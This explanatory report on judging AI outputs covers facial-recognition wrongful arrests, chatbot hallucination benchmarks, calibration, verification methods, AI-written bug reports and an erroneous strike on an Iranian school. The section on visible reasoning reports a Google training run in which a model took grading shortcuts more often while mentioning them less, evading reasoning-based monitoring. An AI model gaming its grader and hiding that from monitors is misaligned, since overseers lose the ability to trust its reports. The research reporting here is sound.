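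A buyer can ask who picked the test cases, which ones they left out, and whether the developers had seen the test cases before. A silent trial is better still. The tool runs on the buyer's own data for a month or two while staff work as usual, without acting on its output. Staff then compare its flags with what they found themselves. This addresses both the vendor's choice of cases and the difference between the vendor's data and the buyer's, but the trial is usually too short to reveal much about rare events.

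### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use of facial recognition combines most of these problems. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with every face in a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs and lists the closest matches with a score for each. The score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many other people's photographs were searched and whether the culprit was in the database.

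Take a system that wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons, and finds the culprit 90 per cent of the time if the culprit is in the database. Suppose there is an even chance of that. Each search then produces 0.45 correct matches on average. The number of wrong ones grows with the database:

| People in the database | Correct matches per search | Wrong matches per search | Chance that a match is right |
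|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |

The officer could see the same high score in all three rows. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but even if the culprit were certain to be among the 10 million, only 8 per cent of matches would be right. Some systems also return a list of the nearest faces however poor the resemblance, so a search for someone who isn't in the database still produces candidates.

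Laboratory tests only partly show how accurate the software is on a particular case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests, relies heavily on posed photographs such as mugshots and visa pictures, whereas a shop camera may capture only half a face in bad light. Error rates can also differ between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, although the top-ranked ones now show very small differences. A police force therefore needs accuracy figures for the algorithm it uses, measured on images as poor as its own.

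Counts of known wrongful arrests in the United States vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, lists at least fourteen, and Biometric Update counts a Florida man, Robert Dillon, as the fifteenth. The real number is probably higher, because these are only the cases that became public. An error rate can't be calculated from them without also knowing the number of searches and of correct matches. The cases do show how investigators treated a match and how much harm a mistake can do, as when Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed.

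The police made a further check in Dillon's case, but it was a weak one. After the software matched him to grainy images from Jacksonville Beach, two witnesses picked his photograph out of a group of similar ones, according to Biometric Update. The police cite this to rebut the charge that they relied on the software alone, and the sheriff of Jacksonville said of arresting someone only on a match, "that's not how it works". But the software had searched a database for someone who looked like the man in the images, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose Dillon whether or not Dillon was guilty. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, according to the AI Incident Database, and said he had never visited the city. Finding out where he was that day would have tested the match far better, because the answer doesn't depend on whether he looked like the man in the images.

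Detroit's police had already made the same mistake in 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. The person who identified him in the line-up was a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video. Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit's police may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

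Few other places have rules this specific. Since October 2024, Maryland has barred police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that police in the United Kingdom use live facial recognition without primary legislation authorising it, and that the government's consultation on a legal framework ran until February 2026. A rule that a match is "only a lead" doesn't achieve much by itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* summarises allegations that officers across the United States bypassed such rules and built cases on matches alone.

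### How often chatbots answer when they don't know

A general-purpose chatbot has no database to search and no list of flags to count, but outsiders test how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The best-known current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) designed its test, *AA-Omniscience*, because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from two older models. On a test of factual questions, one model got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer about half. The other got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, so a ranking by accuracy would have put it slightly ahead.

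Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, not that 59 per cent of all its answers were wrong.

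An analyst who has received an answer needs a different number, the percentage of the model's answers that are wrong. For some models, this can be calculated from the accuracy and net score that the company publishes. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines the current results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures are approximate, and the last column leaves out partial answers.

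| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, but its answers are less likely to be wrong because it can answer more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. Argon's answers are the least likely of the four models' to be wrong, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. Which model suits an analyst depends on how much harm a wrong answer or a missing one would do. An analyst who can easily look up missing answers may prefer Argon, while one who will check every answer anyway may get more from Fable.

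These measurements are precise but narrow. The test has 3,000 questions, so chance would move most of the percentages by only a point or two. But the models answer from memory, without search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and the company removed those that nearly every model got right, so the rest are harder than everyday use. The ship analyst's chatbot was given a cargo manifest and drew a wrong conclusion about the cargo. A model's rate of bad guesses from memory is weak evidence about how often it will misread a document. The rate also doesn't show whether a model guessed or had learned something false, or whether its stated confidence would have warned the reader.

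The figures also go out of date quickly, and a newer model can hallucinate more than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In October, on the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 per cent, and its successor scored 59 per cent in November. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11 per cent at high effort and 4 per cent at medium. An analyst who remembers only that "the new OpenAI model hallucinates half as much" could easily be wrong about the version they are using.

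For a task like reading manifests, an agency would do better to build its own test from past shipments whose contents inspectors have confirmed. Sixty shipments would be enough to support a claim that the chatbot's error rate is under 5 per cent, if it made no mistakes on them. The agency should also include a separate set of manifests that don't reveal what the cargo is, to check whether the chatbot says it can't tell.

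## Reading the confidence a system states about its own answer

About 16 per cent of the hospital tool's flags are real, but tonight's flag is marked "intrusion, 90 per cent". Both numbers could be right, because the 16 per cent is an average over all flags, and a good confidence signal separates the flags that are more likely to be real from the rest. Whether the 90 per cent is a good signal depends on how the tool produced it and how often flags marked 90 per cent have turned out to be real.

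### How systems produce a confidence signal

A classifier that sorts network events into harmless and suspicious weighs features of each event, such as the hour and the volume of data, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until high scores mostly go with the examples that people labelled as attacks. The score can still be very high for an event unlike any of those examples. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than their smaller predecessors but also more overconfident. Rescaling the scores with a single number, fitted to cases not used in training, corrected most of the overconfidence. Some products also show a severity rating or a similarity score as a percentage, so an analyst should ask the vendor whether the figure is meant as a probability.

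Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For a short open answer, the tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "true". The probabilities are harder to interpret over a whole paragraph, because a paragraph usually contains several claims and a low probability may only mean that the same fact could be phrased in many ways. Most chatbots don't show users these probabilities.

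Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the "90 per cent" it writes is generated text like the rest of the answer and need not match the model's underlying probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which such statements were less accurate than those probabilities. Prompts that made the model reason in steps and consider the possible answers gave better calibration than just asking for a rating.

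Another signal is agreement between repeated answers, which an analyst can check just by asking the same question several times. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an older model, for the birthday of one of them and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Any one date would have looked like a fact, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. The researchers also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Repeating a question exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the model makes every time.

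A system can also abstain, for instance by answering that the log doesn't show who logged in. The developer's training largely determines how unsure the model must be before it does this, and that cut-off may not suit the consequences the hospital faces from wrong or missing answers. Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty, as when a chatbot declines a question about malware because of its safety rules. An answer is reassuring only if the model usually abstains when it lacks the information.

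### Correcting a stated 90 per cent

An analyst can check a system's stated confidence against past outcomes, however the system produced it. For example, a vendor might supply 300 flags from other customers, all of which investigators have since resolved.

| Stated confidence | Flags | Proved real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 0 points |

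Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share that proved true, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |stated confidence − share true|,

where n is the number of claims in a group and N is the total. The three groups here are equal, so the error is (20 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 10 points. If the tool had marked 200 of the flags 50 per cent and only 50 at each of the higher levels, with the same gaps, the error would have been 5 points. An analyst looking at a "90 per cent" flag therefore needs the top row of the table more than the average.

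According to that row, the analyst should read the next "90 per cent" as 70 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent threshold for isolating the server but far below the 95 per cent needed to wipe it. Taken at face value, 90 would have looked almost high enough to wipe it. With a sample of 100 flags, the true share probably lies between about 60 and 78 per cent, and the advice would be the same across that range.

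This correction assumes that the hospital's flags resemble the vendor's, and they don't. In the vendor's sample 180 of the 300 flags were real, or 60 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at the hospital. The vendor's customers had two false flags for every three real ones. The hospital has 100 for every 19, which is about eight times as many false flags for each real one. If the tool scores real and false flags in the same way at both places, the 30 false flags in the top row become about 237, against the same 70 real ones. The chance that a "90 per cent" flag is real at the hospital is then

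70 / (70 + 237) ≈ 23 per cent.

The high score raises the likelihood only from 16 to 23 per cent, which is still below the threshold for isolation. A table of the hospital's own resolved flags would not need this adjustment, but at 119 flags a month, each row would take some time to fill.

Testers can use the same table to calculate discrimination, which calibration error does not measure. They pair every true claim with every false one and find the share of pairs in which the true claim has the higher stated confidence, counting each tie as half. The table gives 180 × 120 = 21,600 pairs of a real flag and a false one. The real flag has the higher confidence in 9,300 pairs and the same confidence in 7,000, so the tool's discrimination is (9,300 + 3,500) / 21,600, or about 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

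### Why models guess with confidence

The causes go back to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to produce text like that in an enormous collection. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow none. OpenAI's paper shows that, after this stage, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that the number of facts seen once can be used to estimate how many the model never saw.

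Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests give that answer a lower average score than even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's calibration error on a multiple-choice test was under 1 point before this later training and about 7 points after it.

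How far developers can fix this is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model must give false answers to some possible inputs, but also evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The proof has limited relevance to an analyst because it covers all possible inputs and gives no error rate for particular kinds, such as cargo manifests or server logs. The calibration evidence suggests that models often have a usable signal of uncertainty that their written answers don't convey.

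OpenAI's researchers propose changing how tests score answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the likelihood of being right is above t. With t at 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The hospital's decision threshold follows the same reasoning. An analyst can put such a rule in the question itself, but the three wrong birthdays show that a model may not follow it.

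Developers now ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), its public description of how its models should behave, ranked a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer at all. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks its models to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Measurements show that the companies had not yet met these goals.

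In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues asked models to answer very difficult academic questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The leading models of early 2025 got fewer than one in seven right, yet their calibration errors were typically above 70 points, using a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The researchers had kept only questions that models of the time failed, so the test exaggerates how overconfident those models were in ordinary use.

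Newer models differ widely in how readily they guess, with hallucination rates from 4 to 59 per cent on the AA-Omniscience test in autumn 2026. Scoring seems to influence this, as OpenAI's researchers would expect. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's strong result on Artificial Analysis' overall index partly to fewer hallucinations, so on that ranking at least, a developer gained by making its model guess less. But a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model is right 90 per cent of the time when it states 90 per cent confidence. To check that, an analyst still needs a table comparing stated confidence with accuracy for that model and task.

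### How readers take the signals

A well-calibrated model is of little use if readers can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether they can, with 301 people in the United States and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since superseded. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, had a discrimination of 75 to 78 per cent. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates reached only 59 or 60 per cent, about the same as the hospital tool in the table above.

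On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. The design probably contributed to this, because the researchers chose questions spread across the range of model confidence. The models were therefore right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and a reader who assumed a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. That doesn't explain why the readers discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, because readers who overrate every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

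In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to count as real. An analyst who asks a chatbot to elaborate may therefore become more confident in its answer without being better able to judge whether it is right.

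Readers did respond to the wording, giving lower probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a system that matched its wording to the model's internal probability, by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. This brought readers' calibration and discrimination closer to the model's, but the readers' own answers to the questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them, so doubt about an AI's answer helps most when the reader has another way to find the correct one.

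How a system phrases its doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that opened with "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

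Most of these participants were members of the public, and there is less evidence about professional analysts. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews that evidence for a US national laboratory. It describes one study in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to verbal expressions of probability than to visual ones, but interpreted every format inconsistently. This is a reason not to rely on a shade of colour or the word "likely" alone. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) offers eight visual conventions for marking uncertain passages in AI summaries, but the project was exploratory.

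Telling people why a system is uncertain seems more promising. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which an AI assistant highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts then reviewed more of those cases. For the hospital, "90 per cent, but this type of scanner was not in the training data" would be more useful than "90 per cent" alone, because it gives the analyst something to check.

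### Explanations on a security analyst's screen

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on a security alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. One display showed only confidence bars, and another gave a reason in two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual display, showed what would have changed the recommendation. For example, it might show that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar with a written reason the user could open.

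| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both did significantly better than the confidence bars and the written reasons, but the difference between the top two could have been due to chance. Participants read the written reasons fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. With the confidence bars, 42 per cent of participants said they glanced at them but rarely looked into the details.

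The study is small, with only 96 decisions for each display, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The study had no condition without an explanation and doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so it is unclear whether the better displays helped people reject bad advice or only led them to follow good advice more often. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a higher score is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

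The good result for the counterfactual explanation is still plausible, because the explanation gives the analyst a fact to check. If the alert depends on the source address being on a threat list, the analyst can find out who put it there and when. A fluent paragraph about "a pattern consistent with data theft" doesn't include a specific fact like this to check.

### Why a model's visible reasoning is weak evidence

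Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. Experiments by Turpin and colleagues on older models showed that such reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, though it can look like an honest record of how the model reached its conclusion. Google has since described how a mistake in training can make these omissions more common.

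A model rewarded by an automatic grader during training may find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A model can reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while terms related to shortcuts in its text fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

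Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. They could have found about 89% of the shortcuts by reading the text at the start of training, but only about 64% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

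These figures come from one small run, so they are not an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model hides a shortcut. An analyst cannot tell from the text whether something similar happened in training. Some models may also do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

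Visible reasoning is still worth reading because it can show where the assistant lacked evidence. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes that it found no record of how the intruder got in and will assume a stolen password. The analyst now knows that the password claim is unsupported and should judge it less likely, whatever confidence the assistant then states. The absence of such a statement is little reason to judge the claim more likely, since the reasoning would look just as tidy if the assistant had made the same assumption without stating it.

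## Checking the claim by independent means

Based on the tool's record alone, tonight's flag is about 16 per cent likely to be a real intrusion, and the analyst needs a probability of more than 40 per cent to advise isolating the server. Asking the tool to elaborate is unlikely to close that gap, so the analyst needs evidence that the tool didn't produce.

### From the output back to the evidence

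The first step is to trace the claim to whoever or whatever first recorded the fact. For the server this is the device that counted the outgoing data, and for the Chinese ship it was the cargo manifest. An AI output may name no source, or one that doesn't exist. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it said yes. A search of a legal database would have shown in minutes that the decisions didn't exist.

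The analyst then confirms that the source supports the claim. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular assistants. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. That rate may not apply to other systems or tasks, but the analyst still needs to open the source and find the relevant line. The AI may have written "data theft" in its summary when the hospital's log records only a large transfer.

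A source can also be accurate but out of date. The tool may have flagged the server because it contacted an address on a list of known threats, but a criminal group could have used that address last year and a scanner manufacturer could be using it now. The date that matters is when somebody last observed the fact, because a database updated yesterday can still hold an entry that nobody has checked for years.

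These steps can expose an invented, misread or outdated claim. But if the tool read a current log correctly, the analyst can't tell whether the transfer was theft by rereading that log. For that, the analyst needs evidence from a source the AI did not use, such as the firewall's separate record of connections. Having many documents is not a substitute, because they can share one origin. Every news account of the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, for example, goes back to CNN's four anonymous sources.

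In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched people evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and university students often stayed on a site and judged it by its appearance and content. Professional fact-checkers soon left it to find out what others had written about the organisation behind it, and they reached better-founded conclusions in less time. The sample was small (ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 students), but checking outside sources suits AI outputs well, because fluent text looks much the same whether or not it is true.

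Finally, the analyst looks for evidence that should exist if the claim is false. A harmless transfer should have left a trace, such as a scheduled backup, a maintenance ticket or a scanner sending images at that hour. People who search only for signs of an intruder will usually find some, because a busy network is full of odd events. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, warned analysts about this in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He compared such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but barely helps a doctor decide which illness it is.

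### How far a result should move the likelihood

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To update a likelihood, the analyst converts it to odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiplies:

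odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

The hospital's analyst searches the firewall log for unexplained connections to outside addresses. In this example, such connections appear in 90 per cent of real intrusions and 10 per cent of false flags, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 9. A typical month brings 19 real flags and 100 false ones, so the odds that a flag is real are 0.19 before the check. If the analyst finds such connections, the odds rise to 1.71, which is a probability of 63 per cent.

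Counting flags gives the same answer. The log check would support about 17 of the 19 real flags and 10 of the 100 false ones, so about 17 of the 27 supported flags would be real. The table compares this check with asking the same AI model again. It assumes that the model repeats its answer 95 per cent of the time when it was right and 90 per cent when it was wrong.

| Result | Real flags, of 19 | False flags, of 100 | Likelihood ratio | New likelihood |
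|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows unexplained connections | 17.1 | 10 | 9 | 63% |
| Log shows none | 1.9 | 90 | 0.11 | 2% |
| Model repeats its answer | 18.05 | 90 | 1.06 | 17% |
| Model changes its answer | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 9% |

A repeated answer is nearly worthless, while a changed one halves the odds.

The most important figure to get right is how often the check supports a false flag. If the log supported only 80 per cent of real intrusions instead of 90, a positive result would still mean a 60 per cent chance of a real intrusion. But if it supported 30 per cent of false flags instead of 10, that chance would be only 36 per cent, which is below the threshold. Investigators tend to remember how often a clue turned up in real intrusions, but they seldom look up how often it turned up when nothing was wrong.

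An empty result is strong evidence only if an intruder would have left traces. The firewall is a separate device, but an intruder who controls the server can edit the server's logs. If intruders erased enough traces that the check detected only half of intrusions, an empty result would lower the likelihood of an intrusion to about 10 per cent instead of 2.

The analyst can multiply the ratios of several checks if their errors are independent. A second, independent check as good as the firewall log would raise the likelihood from 63 to 94 per cent, just short of the 95 needed to wipe the server. But a dashboard that displays the same firewall log would add almost nothing.

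### What a check is worth

Without the log check, the server stays connected at 16 per cent, and the expected loss is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 units, since missing an intrusion costs 6. With the check, the hospital isolates the server if the log shows unexplained connections and leaves it alone otherwise. Two mistakes remain possible:

- isolating a clean server, with an expected loss of 0.84 × 0.10 × 4 ≈ 0.34;
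- missing an intruder who left no trace in the log, with an expected loss of 0.16 × 0.10 × 6 ≈ 0.10.

The total is about 0.43, so the check saves 0.53 units and is worth making if it uses less than that. Asking the model again saves nothing, because the server stays connected whether the likelihood ends at 17 or 9 per cent.

Delay also reduces the value of a check. If a real intruder would do 2 of the 6 units of harm while the analyst reads the log, waiting allows those 2 units in the 14.4 per cent of cases where there is an intruder and the log reveals it. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 0.29 units, which reduces the value of the check to 0.24. Delay can make a check not worth doing even when it is accurate and takes little work.

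A check can also lose its value because the claim was too unlikely to begin with. If only 5 per cent of flags were real, finding unexplained connections would raise the likelihood to 32 per cent, which is still too low to justify disconnecting the server. The log check alone could not change the decision, although it could justify a second check. When poor claims become common, each one still takes as long to check, but the average check achieves less.

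### Reports of software vulnerabilities

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, have received a flood of security reports written with chatbots. Anyone can produce a convincing report this way in minutes, but someone who knows the code then has to investigate it. The curl project, which develops a widely used tool for transferring data, paid rewards for genuine reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained of reports that seemed plausible and took great effort to reproduce but turned out to be nonsense, according to heise online's *curl*.

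In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5 per cent of all reports described a genuine vulnerability, compared with more than 15 per cent in earlier years. Three or four people each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. On those figures, the team spent between 30 and 240 working hours per genuine vulnerability.

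Stenberg first tried to filter the reports by who or what had written them. LWN recounts that a form requiring people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards.

Maintainers can filter reports better by asking for a working reproduction, an input that makes the real program fail on their own machine. This moves much of the work to the sender, and a crash is strong evidence because an invented flaw will rarely produce one. The maintainer still has to confirm that the fault lies in the program, because a badly written test script can crash on its own. Machines can do much of this checking. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing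 AI systems had to support each discovery with an input that triggered the flaw. They found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted.

Reproducing a fault doesn't establish that it is a security problem, which also depends on whether an attacker could reach it and gain anything by it. In 2026, curl's maintainers reviewed a batch of 45 AI findings and confirmed five as vulnerabilities, or 11 per cent, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The AI had therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91 per cent. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the maintainer needs to know that a finding is a vulnerability or only that it is a bug.

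Stenberg adds that the 11 per cent was below the 2026 average for vulnerability reports to curl. The share of valid reports had thus more than doubled since 2025. Better AI models may explain some of the increase, as may the end of the rewards, which had attracted people who sent reports without checking them.

A maintainer still needs to check vulnerabilities that an AI system labels "confirmed". In May 2026, Stenberg described a new Anthropic model's report on curl, which listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him calling the word "a little amusing" when the AI itself had done the confirming.

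### The strike on a school in Minab

Analysts cannot try out a missile strike to see whether the target is correct, so they have to check it beforehand by observation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

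A preliminary US military inquiry traced the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base, and the agency's coding still labelled it as military. Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to derive the target coordinates, according to the New York Times report in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Yet satellite images described in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) showed that the watchtowers had gone, that there were three public entrances and a sports field painted on asphalt, and that the walls were blue and pink.

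An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If the reviewers consulted the same database each time, their approvals, like the model's repeated answers about the server, would have been the same whether or not the building was still military.

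Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

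A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to the Reuters report in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that US forces had acted on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It judged that they had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Press accounts of the preliminary inquiry concern the building's label and do not mention the commander. The two explanations are compatible, since a planner could have believed both that the building was military and that a commander was inside. A current look at the site would have tested the first belief, though perhaps not the second.

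As a hypothetical example, if the database were right about 95 per cent of its buildings, the odds that this one was military would be 19 to 1 before anyone checked satellite images. If public entrances and a painted sports field are 50 times as common at schools as at military buildings, seeing them would reduce the probability that the building was military to about 28 per cent. Evidence was also available without satellites. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

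The Decoder cites earlier reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Ten minutes of searching on each would take about 167 hours, or one long working day for 20 people, so the likely defence that there were too many targets to check is weak. For buildings that had been on a list for years, planners could have done the searches well before the war.

#### What part AI played

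The accounts disagree about this. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list over decades. They described the base as a fixed target chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving ones. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers can.

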